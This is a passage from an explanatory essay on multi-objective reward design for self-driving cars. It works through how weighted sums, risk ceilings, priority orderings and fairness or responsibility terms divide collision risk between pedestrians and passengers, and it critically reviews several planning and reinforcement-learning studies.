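It still fails the test that seven of the nine older rewards failed. Without discounting, a full route scores 100, a crash halfway scores 50 − 1 = 49, and staying parked scores 0. T would have to exceed 50 for staying parked to score higher than a crash halfway. To require no more than one crash per 800,000 km on 10 km trips, T would have to be 8 million.

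When this car crashes, most of the points it loses are those it would have earned on the rest of the route. It loses 91 points compared with finishing if it crashes a tenth of the way along, but only 11 if it crashes nine tenths of the way along, so it loses less by crashing as it nears its destination. Even 11 points is a good reason to finish safely when that is possible, which helps explain how a car with such a lenient reward could have so few collisions.

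The small penalty for a collision matters more when the car cannot finish its route safely. Suppose a stopped vehicle blocks the road halfway along the route and will not move. The car gets 50 points if it waits. Trying to squeeze past earns it 100 if it gets through and finishes, and 49 if it crashes, so trying scores better on average whenever the chance of success is above 1 in 51. The same is true if a person is blocking the road, because T is 1 for any collision.

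## What can a weighted sum of harms not express?

Some views about who should bear a danger do not correspond to any set of weights. The example with the pedestrian and the truck contains one. Suppose a designer gives pedestrian risk a weight of w and passenger risk a weight of 1 − w, and the car picks the manoeuvre with the lowest weighted sum. The costs are

- swerving towards the truck: 1 × w + 9 × (1 − w) = 9 − 8w
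- swerving halfway: 6 × w + 6 × (1 − w) = 6
- holding the lane: 9 × w + 1 × (1 − w) = 1 + 8w

| Weight on the pedestrian | Swerve | Halfway | Hold | The car's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.2 | 6 | 1.8 | Hold |
| 0.4 | 5.8 | 6 | 4.2 | Hold |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 5 | Swerve or hold (tie) |
| 0.6 | 4.2 | 6 | 5.8 | Swerve |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 6 | 8.2 | Swerve |

Swerving halfway gives a weighted sum of 6 at every weight, and at least one of the other two manoeuvres always gives 5 or less. A car that minimises the sum therefore never swerves halfway, even though neither alternative is safer for both people. A designer who wants the two people to share the danger evenly can't get that by tuning w. Raising w from 0.49 to 0.51 cuts the pedestrian's risk from 9 to 1 and increases the passenger's from 1 to 9.

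This is a defect for somebody who would accept a little more total risk so that nobody has to bear a risk of 9. Somebody who only wants the least total harm would not swerve halfway anyway, because it has a total risk of 12, against 10 for each of the other two options.

### The policies that weights can reach

Manoeuvres can be plotted on a graph with pedestrian risk on the horizontal axis and passenger risk on the vertical axis. Each set of weights gives a family of parallel straight lines, and all the points on one line have the same weighted sum. To find the manoeuvre with the lowest sum, we slide the line towards the origin until it touches only the last manoeuvre. The straight line from swerving (1, 9) to holding (9, 1) passes through (5, 5), and swerving halfway, at (6, 6), is farther from the origin than that line. Whatever its slope, the sliding line passes (6, 6) before it reaches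 the last of the other two points, so no weights select swerving halfway. The front is called concave there.

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) defines a convex coverage set as a set of policies that includes a best one for every possible set of weights. In the example, the convex coverage set contains swerving and holding, while the Pareto front contains all three manoeuvres. Deschamps and colleagues give a similar case for a self-driving car scored on speed and comfort, where one undominated policy lies on a concave part of the Pareto front between two others, so no weights select it.

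Li and Okhrin's collision formula, P = exp(−D²/2), gives a rough idea of when such dents arise in traffic. Suppose a car has to steer somewhere between two equally vulnerable people, and ignore the preliminary check for overlapping boxes. If the people are four standard deviations of the prediction apart, driving down the middle gives each a collision probability of about 14 per cent. The two probabilities add up to about 27 per cent, compared with about 100 for driving straight at one person, so equal weights favour the middle. If the people are only 1.5 standard deviations apart, the middle gives each about 75 per cent, for a sum of 151. Driving straight at one gives 100 and 32, for a sum of 132, so equal weights favour that instead. With this formula, at least, a weighted sum selects the compromise only when the people are far enough apart.

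Pathare's policy for trucks and Apple's self-play policy each train one neural network on randomly drawn weights, so that it works for any choice of weights. Deschamps and colleagues list several general-purpose methods of this kind. Envelope reuses stored experience to learn faster, and PG-MORL can handle continuous actions such as steering angles. A later method, PD-MORL, beat Envelope on tasks with discrete actions and PG-MORL on tasks with continuous ones.

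These methods can recover only a convex coverage set, and Deschamps and colleagues criticize some of the papers for blurring the difference between that and the full Pareto set. In the truck example, as the weight rises from 0 to 1, the car holds its lane up to 0.5 and then steers towards the truck, without ever choosing a compromise between the two. *In Search for Architectures and Loss Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which proposes several such networks, lists the missing concave regions among its limitations. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) avoids the problem by giving the network a desired return instead of weights, so a user could ask for (6, 6) directly. *gTLO* (2022) keeps one network for many preferences but replaces the weighted sum with a nonlinear rule.

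*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) tested a weighted sum with eleven sets of weights on a treasure-hunting game with a concave front. The weighted sum missed large parts of the front. Pareto Q-learning, which keeps track of undominated lists of scores instead of a single total, found most of the solutions. It settled after 60,000 steps, while the weighted sum kept changing until about 150,000.

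Even a nonlinear rule that can select a policy in theory needs a learning algorithm that can find and keep that policy. The same experiment also tested the Chebyshev rule, which scores a policy by its largest weighted shortfall on any one objective. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) recommends this rule for covering the whole front, but in the treasure game it also left large gaps and lost some solutions that it had found earlier in training.

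### Averaging before or after

So far the car has always done the same thing in the same situation. If it may also act at random, it could toss a fair coin to choose between swerving and holding. Over many encounters, the pedestrian and the passenger would then each face an average risk of (1 + 9)/2 = 5, which is lower than the risk either faces when the car swerves halfway.

*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* proves that, once random policies are allowed, weighted sums can reach every policy on the front. (Strictly, the proof covers the "weakly" optimal policies, which no other policy beats on every objective at once.) Hayes and colleagues also report that random mixtures of policies from a convex coverage set are enough to build the whole front. In the truck example, the weighted sum can now reach the whole front because the coin dominates swerving halfway, which drops off it. But the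 weighted sum can reach the coin only as a tie. At w = 0.5, swerving, holding and every coin, fair or loaded, have a weighted harm of exactly 5, so training with equal weights does not favor tossing a fair coin over holding the lane every time.

Whether the coin really is better than swerving halfway depends on when one does the averaging. Researchers distinguish two ways:

scalarized expected return = u(E[return])

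expected scalarized return = E[u(return)]

E is the average over many runs, and u is the rule that turns a list of scores into one number. The first formula averages each person's score over the runs and then applies u, while the second applies u to the scores from each run and then averages the results. With a weighted sum, both formulas always give the same result, so designers who use one don't have to choose between them.

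A rule that minimises the risk of the worst-off person gives different results when applied to average risks and when applied to each encounter. The coin flip gives that person an average risk of 5, compared with 6 for swerving halfway, so the coin flip is better on average. But in every encounter the coin flip leaves someone with a risk of 9, so swerving halfway is better when each encounter is judged separately.

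Hayes and colleagues use a commuter to illustrate the choice between judging average outcomes and judging each run. If the employer is flexible, early days make up for late ones, so the average matters. If the employer fines every late arrival, the commuter has to be on time every day. Mannion, Heintz and colleagues, in *Multi-Objective Decision Making for Trustworthy AI*, argue for judging each run when the safety of a single decision is paramount, as in medical treatment, and for judging averages when fairness is the concern, as when a government divides funding over a series of decisions. A car meeting a pedestrian seems to fit both cases. Risks may even out over the thousands of encounters a manufacturer's cars have, but a pedestrian injured in one encounter is not helped by safe outcomes in the others.

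A risk score is an average over encounters that end in a collision and encounters that don't. Suppose the designer applies the worst-off rule to the injuries in each encounter rather than to the risk scores, and no encounter injures both people. The worse injury in an encounter is then the only injury, so its average over all encounters is the sum of the two risks.

| What the worst-off rule looks at | Swerve | Halfway | Hold | Coin |
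|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average risks over many encounters | 9 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| The risks in each encounter | 9 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| The injuries in each encounter | 10 | 12 | 10 | 10 |

In the last row, a rule meant to protect the worst-off person ranks the options in the same order as equal weights do, with swerving halfway last. A designer could end up with either of the last two rows without noticing, because some rewards use estimated risks and others penalise only collisions that occur in the simulator.

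Judging each run also makes learning harder. Standard algorithms value an action by adding the next reward to the best score the car can still get afterwards. This assumes that the best way to continue does not depend on what has already happened, but under a worst-off rule it does. Deschamps and colleagues describe a delivery truck that has two clients and is scored by the one it serves less, so its choices have to depend on how much it has already served each client. One method picks a fixed policy at random before each trip. It could serve only one client on some trips and only the other on the rest, which is fair on average but leaves one client with nothing on every trip.

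Randomness may also be unacceptable in itself. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a dam controller that might randomly open the gates and flood a town, which would be unacceptable even if its average performance were good. People may feel the same about a car that chooses at random whom to endanger.

### Harsanyi's theorem and Diamond's coin

The main argument for adding up harms comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who proved in 1955 that some modest-looking premises leave no alternative. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, restate the premises as follows:

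1. Each person's preferences fit a utility function, a scale on which the value of a gamble is the average value of its possible outcomes.
2. The preferences of the group also fit a utility function.
3. If two gambles have the same expected utility for every individual, they have the same expected utility for the group.

These premises imply that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. The third premise implies that an option's value to the group depends only on the individuals' expected utilities. The second implies that the value of a coin toss between two options is exactly midway between the values of those options. Only a weighted sum, plus perhaps a constant, meets both conditions for every possible gamble.

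The theorem does not determine the weights. Its premises allow a weight to be zero or negative unless we add another, that the group must prefer any option that is better for someone and worse for nobody. The theorem also applies to utilities, which are not the same as harm scores. In the planner's harm formula, risk is roughly the probability of a serious injury. A person's expected loss would be proportional to that probability if all serious injuries were equally bad, but they are not. So even someone who accepts all the premises has only a partial argument for adding up the harm scores.

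In 1967 another economist, Peter Diamond, attacked the second premise. Suppose it is equally good, from the group's point of view, for either of two people to receive a benefit. The premise then implies that tossing a coin for the benefit is no better than giving it to the first person. Diamond thought the coin was better because it gives the second person a chance. In the truck example, equal weights give swerving, holding the lane and tossing a coin the same weighted harm of 5. But a car that always holds its lane gives every pedestrian a harm of 9, while one that tosses a coin at least shares the risk between pedestrians and passengers.

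Harsanyi defended his premise in a 1975 reply, arguing that decisions on behalf of society should meet the same standards of rationality as a person's decisions for himself. A related reply is that if tossing a coin is better than holding the lane, the car ought to toss again every time the coin lands on holding the lane. Mark Machina, an economist who defended preferences of this kind in 1989, answered that the loser has already had a fair chance. His example was a mother who tosses a coin to decide which child gets a treat and sees no reason to toss again when the loser complains.

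The philosopher John Broome suggested keeping the premise and counting unfairness as a harm. Being hit after a fair draw is then a different outcome from being hit without having had a chance of being spared, and the sum gets an extra term for the difference. The theorem still holds, but the reward has to depend on how the car reached its decision as well as on who got hurt. And if every preference that seems to violate the premises can be explained by describing the outcomes more finely, the premises no longer rule anything out, so Broome needed limits on which differences between outcomes may count.

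The sum is also easier to defend in traffic because people are sometimes pedestrians and sometimes passengers. If everyone were a pedestrian as often as a passenger, a car that always held its lane would give each person an average risk of (9 + 1)/2 = 5, the same as the coin, because chance would already decide who was on foot. But children and people without cars are on foot far more than most. I think Diamond's objection keeps much of its force for them, though it supports dividing risk more fairly over many encounters, which doesn't require cars to toss coins.

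### Is one number enough?

A separate dispute, about intelligence in general, involves some of the same questions. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesised that maximising a scalar reward, a single number at each step, is enough to produce the abilities that researchers study in natural and artificial intelligence. They held that such a reward could represent weighted combinations of objectives and risk aversion, and they regarded multi-objective learning as a specialised case.

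In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) replied that a single-number reward is a special case, a list of rewards with only one entry. Any list can be collapsed into one number, but the separate entries can't then be recovered. They accepted that a scalar can hold a weighted sum, but objected that weighted sums miss the concave parts of the Pareto front and cannot express a strict order of priority.

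They also argued that a self-driving car that learns about fuel separately from its other objectives can adapt to a rise in fuel prices without retraining. This is a good reason to keep the scores separate during training, but it isn't an argument against weighted sums, because a network that takes weights as an input can also adapt to fuel prices. Such a network may still be unable to swerve halfway.

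Skalse and Abate replaced much of this argument with proofs. They studied rewards that are scalar and Markovian, meaning that each step's reward depends only on the current state and action. Whether such a reward can express a task depends largely on what "express" means. If the reward only has to make the right policy optimal, it can express any policy that always does the same thing in the same state. A designer who wants the car to swerve halfway can award a point for swerving halfway, but the designer has then worked out the answer beforehand and written it into the reward.

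They therefore set a stricter test, in which the reward has to rank all policies correctly. Training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to distinguish better from worse among imperfect ones. Under this test, they proved that a scalar reward can represent a rule about several objectives only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. Apart from trivial cases, no scalar reward can reproduce a worst-off rule, a priority ordering, or a rule that maximises one objective once another has reached a threshold.

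In the truck example, no weights reproduce the worst-off rule's ranking. Applied to average harms, that rule puts the coin first (5), swerving halfway second (6), and swerving and holding tied for last (9). A weighted sum ties swerving and holding only at w = 0.5, where the coin ties with them too. This doesn't contradict the proof that weighted sums can reach every policy on the front, because a sum can rank a policy as tied for best and still order the others differently from the worst-off rule.

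A second theorem contradicts the claim that a scalar reward can represent risk aversion, at least for Markovian rewards. Skalse and Abate give the example of preferring a guaranteed score of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this preference by giving each extra point less value than the one before. Skalse and Abate proved that, with a discount factor of at least 0.5, a second reward that ranks every conceivable drive in the same order as the first can only rescale the returns and add a constant, so it can't make each extra point worth less. Exceptions exist in particular environments, but using them takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and the resulting reward would not carry over to another one.

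Their third result is about instructions that refer to what could happen, such as that a machine should always be able to return to where it started. A driving instructor's version might be never to go so fast that you couldn't stop if a child ran out. A reward for what happens on a drive does not capture this, because on most drives no child runs out. For any one environment, one could penalise every state in which the car is going too fast to stop. But no single reward of the ordinary kind captures the instruction in every environment, because whether the car could stop depends on the brakes, the road surface and what is hidden behind the parked cars.

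A designer can partly get around the restriction to Markovian rewards by adding a running record of past harm to what the car observes, so that the reward can depend on the whole trip. That helps with rules that judge each run, but not with a rule that judges averages across runs. Under any single reward, the expected return of tossing a coin to choose between swerving and holding is midway between the expected returns of those two actions, so it can never be higher than both. Harsanyi uses the same step to get from his second premise to the weighted sum, and a designer who agrees with Diamond has to reject it.

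These limits don't rule out reinforcement learning with several objectives. Skalse and Abate list existing algorithms for priority orderings, thresholds and risk aversion, and they sketch a general method for any rule smooth enough that a program can calculate how a small change in the policy affects it. They leave open how much worse a car would drive if its designers used the closest scalar reward, which may matter more to a carmaker than whether an exact match exists.

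## What do risk limits, priority orderings and fairness terms change?

No set of weights makes the car swerve halfway in the truck example, although only that manoeuvre keeps both people's risk at 6. A designer who wants the compromise has to change the rule. The car could have a ceiling on anyone's risk, settle one person's safety before it looks at the other's, or pay a penalty for spreading risk unevenly. It could also count a person's risk at less than full value because of something that person did. The rules disagree about the same three manoeuvres:

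| Rule | Swerve | Halfway | Hold | The car's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average risk | 5 | 6 | 5 | Swerve or hold (tie) |
| Nobody's risk above 7 | Excluded | Allowed | Excluded | Halfway |
| Pedestrian's risk first | 1 | 6 | 9 | Swerve |
| Average risk plus inequality | 13 | 6 | 13 | Halfway |
| Pedestrian's risk counted at half | 9.5 | 9 | 5.5 | Hold |

### A ceiling on anyone's risk

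A ceiling of 7 rules out both swerving, which gives the passenger 9, and holding the lane, which gives the pedestrian 9. Any ceiling from 6 to just under 9 has the same effect, so it doesn't have to be set as precisely as a weight near 0.5.

A ceiling of 9 permits all three manoeuvres and a ceiling of 5 permits none, so the car also needs a rule for choosing among permitted manoeuvres and a fallback for when there are none. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner has both. Li and Okhrin later took most of their cost terms from it, although it is not a learning system. The planner sorts its candidate paths into four levels of validity and chooses only from the highest level available. A path that exceeds the maximum acceptable risk drops to a lower level. Among valid paths, the planner adds up cost terms for risk, comfort and mobility (how quickly the car gets where it is going) and picks the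 path with the lowest total. If no path is valid, it chooses by risk alone.

Geisslinger and colleagues illustrate the risk limit with a car behind some cyclists. Overtaking would exceed the limit, so the car stays behind them however long the delay, provided that staying behind remains a valid option. With a weighted sum, a long enough delay would justify overtaking.

They do not say how high the ceiling on risk should be, but they argue that speed limits and rules on following distance already imply some acceptable level. They also argue that the safety of human drivers gives a first indication, though the public will probably demand more safety from a machine. The ceiling can't be zero, because a car allowed no risk can't move, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

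A limit also has no effect on differences below it. With a limit of 7, the car would reject a manoeuvre that gave one person 7.1 and the other nothing, but accept one that gave both people 6.9, for a total of 13.8.

### Limits in training

A planner can check each candidate path against a ceiling. A reinforcement learner has no such list, so the limit has to enter through its score. In constrained reinforcement learning, the learner keeps two totals for each policy π: the expected return J(π) and the expected discounted cost D(π), which in this case measures risk. The task is to

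maximise J(π) subject to D(π) ≤ η

where η is the cost limit. A common method combines the two totals using a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which is zero or positive:

J(π) − λ·(D(π) − η)

Training changes the policy to raise this quantity, while the algorithm adjusts λ to lower it. Suppose the limit is 0.6, λ is 2 and the current policy has a risk of 0.9. The risk is over the limit, so the algorithm raises λ, say to 2.15. Each unit of risk now subtracts more points, so the next updates favour more cautious driving. If the risk falls to 0.5, the algorithm lowers λ again.

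The multiplier is therefore a weight on risk set by the algorithm instead of the designer. This solves one of the problems with units. Doubling all the points for progress halves the effective weight on risk in a weighted sum, but in constrained learning λ can double to match, and the best policy stays the same. There is still an exchange rate between risk and progress. If training settles with the limit just met, λ is roughly the reward the car could gain per unit of extra risk, and anyone with access to the training run could look it up and ask whether it is defensible.

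D(π) is an average over many drives, so a limit on it does not protect each person in each encounter. Suppose the average risk may be at most 7 for the pedestrian and 7 for the passenger. A car that swerves in 25% to 75% of encounters and holds its lane in the rest satisfies both limits. But it exposes someone to a risk of 9 in every encounter, which the same limit on each manoeuvre would forbid.

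### Settling one objective before the next

A priority ordering compares manoeuvres on the most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties. If the pedestrian's risk comes first, the car swerves, because that gives the pedestrian the lowest available risk, 1, and the passenger's risk of 9 isn't considered. The car would still swerve if holding the lane gave the pedestrian 1.01 instead of 9, even though swerving would then lower the pedestrian's risk by only 0.01 while raising the passenger's by 8.

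Designers usually soften this with a tolerance, which keeps every option that comes close enough to the best. In the truck example:

- with a tolerance below 5, the car swerves
- from 5 to just under 8, swerving halfway also gets through, and the car picks it for the passenger's sake
- from 8 upwards, all three get through, and the car holds its lane.

So a rule that nominally puts the pedestrian first can select the manoeuvre that is worst for the pedestrian.

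An early deep-learning version for driving came from Li and Czarnecki (2018), in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their car ruled out impossible lane changes, then considered safety, then traffic rules, then comfort and speed. At each stage i, it kept the actions a that satisfied

Qᵢ(a) ≥ best Qᵢ + τᵢ

Here Qᵢ(a) is the learner's estimated return on objective i after action a, "best" means the best among the actions not yet ruled out, and τᵢ is the tolerance, written as a negative number. The car lost one safety point for colliding, or for being less than three seconds from impact and still closing. The tolerance for safety was 0.2 during training, and Li and Czarnecki adjusted it by hand before testing.

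Li and Czarnecki tested three cars on 1,000 random drives through a simulated intersection. The car trained on a weighted sum collided in 32.9 per cent of drives. The car with a priority ordering collided in 10.9 per cent, and a version that also judged the danger from each nearby vehicle separately collided in 3.6 per cent. After 30 hours of training, the weighted-sum car still had no acceptable policy, and other weights did not help much. Li and Czarnecki concede that good weights may exist but be hard to find, since every attempt means retraining. The experiment suggests that the ordering made the task easier to learn, but it doesn't rule out that a weighted sum could have done as well. Even the lowest of the three collision rates was still terrible.

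Small concessions also add up. Li and Czarnecki point out that an older form of the method, which sets a fixed threshold for each objective, can produce arbitrarily bad policies. Their version guarantees that an objective's return falls short of the best available by at most the tolerance divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. With a tolerance of 0.2 and γ = 0.9, that shortfall can reach 2 points, twice the penalty for a crash.

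Putting one person's safety ahead of another's is more contentious than putting safety ahead of comfort, which few people would oppose. Li and Czarnecki did not try to rank people's safety, because their simulation contained only vehicles. Li and Okhrin mention a 2020 controller by Wang and colleagues that ranks road users and reduces their risks in that order.

### Equality and the worst-off

Geisslinger and colleagues chose a third approach, which keeps the weighted sum but adds terms that depend on how the risk is spread. Their starting point is the average risk, which they call the Bayes principle:

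J_B = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n

The equality term, J_E, is the average gap between the risks of any two road users. With only a pedestrian and a passenger, it is simply the difference between them. Swerving and holding the lane both have an average risk of 5 and a gap of 8, and swerving halfway has an average of 6 and no gap. If w_B is the weight on average risk and w_E the weight on equality, the costs are

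- swerving or holding: 5·w_B + 8·w_E
- swerving halfway: 6·w_B

Swerving halfway wins once w_E exceeds one eighth of w_B.

A larger w_E can make the car prefer an option that helps nobody and puts someone in more danger, which philosophers call levelling down. Suppose the car can either hold its lane, with a risk of 9 for the pedestrian and 1 for the passenger, or do something that gives both a risk of 9. Holding the lane has a penalty of 5·w_B + 8·w_E. The other option closes the gap, so its penalty is 9·w_B, which is lower whenever w_E is more than half of w_B. Above that threshold, whatever the number of people, the two terms together reward the car for raising the safest person's risk towards everyone else's.

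Geisslinger and colleagues tested their planner with equal weights, as did Li and Okhrin, so both designs are well above one half. A planner could avoid the problem by discarding dominated paths before it applies the equality term. This is harder for a learner that receives only a total cost.

The term for the worst-off, J_M, comes from the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice, which gives priority to the people who do worst. Applied to risk, that idea would select swerving halfway, where the highest risk is 6. But J_M looks at harm and ignores probability:

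J_M = (the greatest harm to anyone)^γ, with γ ≥ 1

(This γ is separate from the discount factor in reinforcement learning.) Geisslinger and colleagues want the term because a likely bruise and an unlikely death can have the same risk score. Since harm is never above 1, a larger γ shrinks the term, which partly makes up for the fact that the term ignores how improbable the worst outcomes are.

Li and Okhrin's constants give harm values of about 0.06 for the pedestrian and 0.22 for a passenger whose car hits a truck. If holding the lane carries no chance of hitting the truck, J_M favours holding the lane, no matter how likely the car is to hit the pedestrian or how unlikely it would otherwise be to hit the truck. Raising γ to 2 reduces 0.22 to about 0.05 and 0.06 to less than 0.004, so J_M matters less, but the order stays the same.

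A term named for the worst-off can therefore favour endangering the pedestrian, while the equality term favours sharing the danger. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Kirchmair and Paulo raised this kind of objection in 2023, arguing that the planner takes some of its principles out of context and that the principles can directly conflict.

### Discounting the risk of people who break the rules

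The last of the planner's terms reduces the weight on people who are responsible for the danger. The complete cost of risk is

J_risk = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R

where J_R adds up each person's risk multiplied by a responsibility score between 0 and 1. (The preprint misprints the formula, with J_B in place of J_R at the end, so that the average risk cancels out.) A score of 0.5 is meant to halve the weight on that person's risk. The score never reaches 1, because the planner would then stop caring about the person altogether.

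The printed definition of J_R also lacks the division by the number of road users that J_B has. Taken literally, the definition would reward the planner for endangering the responsible person whenever two people are involved and the score is above 0.5. Geisslinger and colleagues say they meant to prevent this, and the term works as they describe once the division is restored.

Suppose the pedestrian in the truck example crossed illegally and has a score of 0.5. The sum of the two risks is then 0.5 + 9 = 9.5 for swerving, 3 + 6 = 9 for swerving halfway, and 4.5 + 1 = 5.5 for holding the lane. A car that minimizes only this sum holds its lane. Any discount would have this result, because swerving and holding the lane tie without one. An equality term can still protect the pedestrian, since the discount applies only to the average. If w_E equals w_B, swerving halfway has by far the lowest total,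 and the car holds its lane only if w_E is below about 0.22 of w_B.

Geisslinger and colleagues give two reasons for the discount. People who obey the rules rely on others to do the same, so it seems fair that those who create a danger should bear more of it. Pedestrians may also learn that self-driving cars always stop, and start walking out in front of them. The planner detects violations by calculating the area each road user could physically and legally reach. If a possible collision lies outside that area, that road user would be responsible for it. They leave how much responsibility each violation deserves to further research.

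Cars and trucks get a small score even when they break no rules, because their mass and speed create most of the danger in traffic. A driver who could hit another vehicle from behind also gets a small score. These scores can help pedestrians. If the passenger's risk counted for a tenth less because of the car's mass, swerving would be preferred, at 9.1 against 9.9.

The discount for heavy vehicles seems easier to defend than the one for crossing illegally. A car can estimate another vehicle's mass reasonably well, and a driver chooses to bring that mass onto the road. It can't determine why someone has run into the street. Geisslinger and colleagues accept that the planner won't have enough information to distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is running for his life. The same is true of a child who doesn't know the rules. The size of the penalty also matters. Crossing in the wrong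 place is usually punished with a small fine, but here it raises the pedestrian's risk from 6 or less to 9. The discount can deter only people who know about it and think of it before they step out.

The discount also applies in cases that the argument for it doesn't cover. On valid paths, risk is weighed against comfort and mobility, so counting the pedestrian's risk at half makes it easier for a few seconds of saved time to outweigh it. Fairness between the pedestrian and the passenger may justify a discount when one of them has to bear the danger, but it doesn't justify braking later for someone just because she crossed at the wrong place. A designer could avoid this by applying the discount only when protecting the pedestrian would endanger someone else.

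### The planner in 2,000 scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner through 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and some built by hand to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard planner that ignored risk. They left out the responsibility term because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about the effect of that term's discount.

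Most risks were close to zero, so the comparison covers the 100 highest values for each group. Other road users faced lower risks under the ethical planner than under the selfish one, and pedestrians and cyclists benefited most. The car's own risk stayed about the same or rose slightly. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced the highest risks, because a collision hurts them more.

This result follows partly from the study's design, because the ethical planner minimised the same risk estimates that the researchers then used to judge it. Injuries in simulated crashes are a more independent check, and they showed a smaller advantage. Total harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to errors in the risk model and the small number of crashes. That is plausible, but it remains unclear how much the lower risk scores improved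 safety.

### A learned policy under a cost limit

Li and Okhrin used three of these terms in reinforcement learning. In the mode they call ethical, the cost combines terms for average risk, equality and the worst-off, each with a weight of 3.33. In the selfish mode, the cost is ten times the average risk to the car itself. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit.

High-risk moments were rare in the training data, and most costs were close to zero. Replaying past experience at random would rarely show the learner these moments, so Li and Okhrin made it replay moments with a surprising reward or cost more often. They also gave it a memory of recent observations. They trained it with cost limits of 0.6, 0.75 and 1.0 on 1,300 scenarios from the Waymo Open Dataset, a collection of traffic recordings from six American cities, and tested it on 75 held-out scenarios.

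The results for a limit of 0.6 appear below with three versions that had no limit. The figures after ± show the spread.

| Training | Risk to others | Risk to the car |
|---|---|---|
| No risk cost | 0.398 ± 0.177 | 0.082 ± 0.054 |
| Selfish cost, as a plain penalty | 0.164 ± 0.112 | 0.040 ± 0.012 |
| Ethical cost, as a plain penalty | 0.158 ± 0.135 | 0.045 ± 0.015 |
| Selfish cost, with a limit | 0.099 ± 0.070 | 0.041 ± 0.014 |
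| Ethical cost, with a limit | 0.071 ± 0.074 | 0.029 ± 0.016 |

The ethical car with a limit posed 82 per cent less risk to others than the car with no risk cost. Subtracting the ethical cost from the reward, without a limit, achieved nearly three quarters of that reduction. Subtracting the selfish cost did almost as much, presumably because avoiding collisions to reduce the car's own risk also protects the people it would have hit. The two costs led to visibly different results only with the limit in place, and even then the gap between the selfish car (0.099) and the ethical car (0.071) was small compared with the spreads. The ethical car may well be safer on average, but it would not be safer in every scenario.

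The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of having a limit, either, because the plain penalty was fixed while the multiplier could rise during training. A larger fixed penalty might have worked as well as the limit did.

Setting a limit also did not ensure that the car kept to it. With a limit of 1.0, only the complete system settled below it in training, while the versions without the special replay or without memory did not do so reliably. In the version without the replay, tightening the limit from 1.0 to 0.6 raised the risk to others from 0.134 to 0.165. In the complete system, tighter limits reduced the risk to others in the ethical mode, from 0.099 to 0.088 and then 0.071. In the selfish mode, it rose from 0.119 to 0.157 before falling to 0.099, although Li and Okhrin report that tighter limits reduced risk in both modes.

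The paper describes as surprising that the ethical car was also safer for its own passengers than the selfish one, and concludes that cooperative driving benefits everyone. The ethical car was safer for its passengers at the two tighter risk limits, but at a limit of 1.0 the selfish car had the lower risk, 0.025 against 0.031. A policy that perfectly minimised the risk to its own passengers would never have the higher risk. A likely explanation for the selfish car's worse results at the tighter limits is that the same limit is less strict for it. The limit leaves out the selfish car's risk to others, which is usually larger, so the car can meet it with less cautious driving.

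In one scenario, the car follows a cyclist along a two-way road with a queue of oncoming traffic. The complete system stayed behind the cyclist, while the other versions tried to squeeze past. In another, a vehicle turns into the car's path from the right. The complete system yielded although it had the right of way, but two of the other versions, including the one with no risk cost, hit the vehicle.

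The study leaves the question of pedestrians against passengers mostly unanswered. "Risk to others" combines pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles into one figure, so it doesn't show how much pedestrians benefited. Li and Okhrin deliberately treated all road users equally and suggest raising the weights on vulnerable ones if more protection is wanted. The learner also had perfect perception, an assumption that matters most for the people who are hardest to detect. The moral weights are still part of the cost that the limit applies to. Doubling all three has the same effect as halving the limit, so a limit of 0.6 can't be interpreted without knowing the weights.

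These figures come from *Learning to Drive Ethically*. Li and Okhrin revised the paper in November 2025, putting more emphasis on controlling rare dangers, and retitled it *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving*.

### Accepting some risk for other people

*Considering Perspectives* found a more conventional trade-off. Like Geisslinger's system, it uses a planner rather than a learned policy. It tested the selfish planner, the collective planner, which minimises the average of the car's risk and the risk to others, and a planner that minimises only the risk to others. The collective planner uses an equally weighted sum, with no equality term or risk ceiling. The experiment shows what changes when the sum includes the risk to other people at all.

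Across 683 simulated scenarios, the collective planner exposed the car to 7.5 to 8.7 per cent more risk than the selfish one did, but reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The car made similar progress under both planners, covering about 52 metres on average at the T-junctions that made up 547 of the scenarios. Minimising only the risk to others did worst overall, because it put the car in considerably more danger without consistently making others much safer than the collective planner did.

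The size of the benefit depends on assumptions about what other drivers expect. The planner estimates how well each driver can predict the car's next move, and counts a manoeuvre as riskier for drivers it would surprise. In one scenario, the car merged into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict it well, and slowed down to take a larger gap behind them when they couldn't. Few good models of other people's expectations exist yet, so the researchers set three levels of uncertainty by hand. The range from 8.4 to 22.3 per cent reflects those settings.

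The other road users in the simulation did not react to the car, so a driver whom it cut off would keep driving as before. The scenarios consisted of merges, junctions and motorway traffic, and the severity model was based on the energy of the impact, not on how fragile the person was. The trade-off that the study measured, slightly more risk for the car and much less for everyone else, is therefore between people in vehicles. It could be more favourable for pedestrians, who are more vulnerable in a collision, but the study did not test this.

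## Can the weights be calculated or learned instead of chosen by hand?

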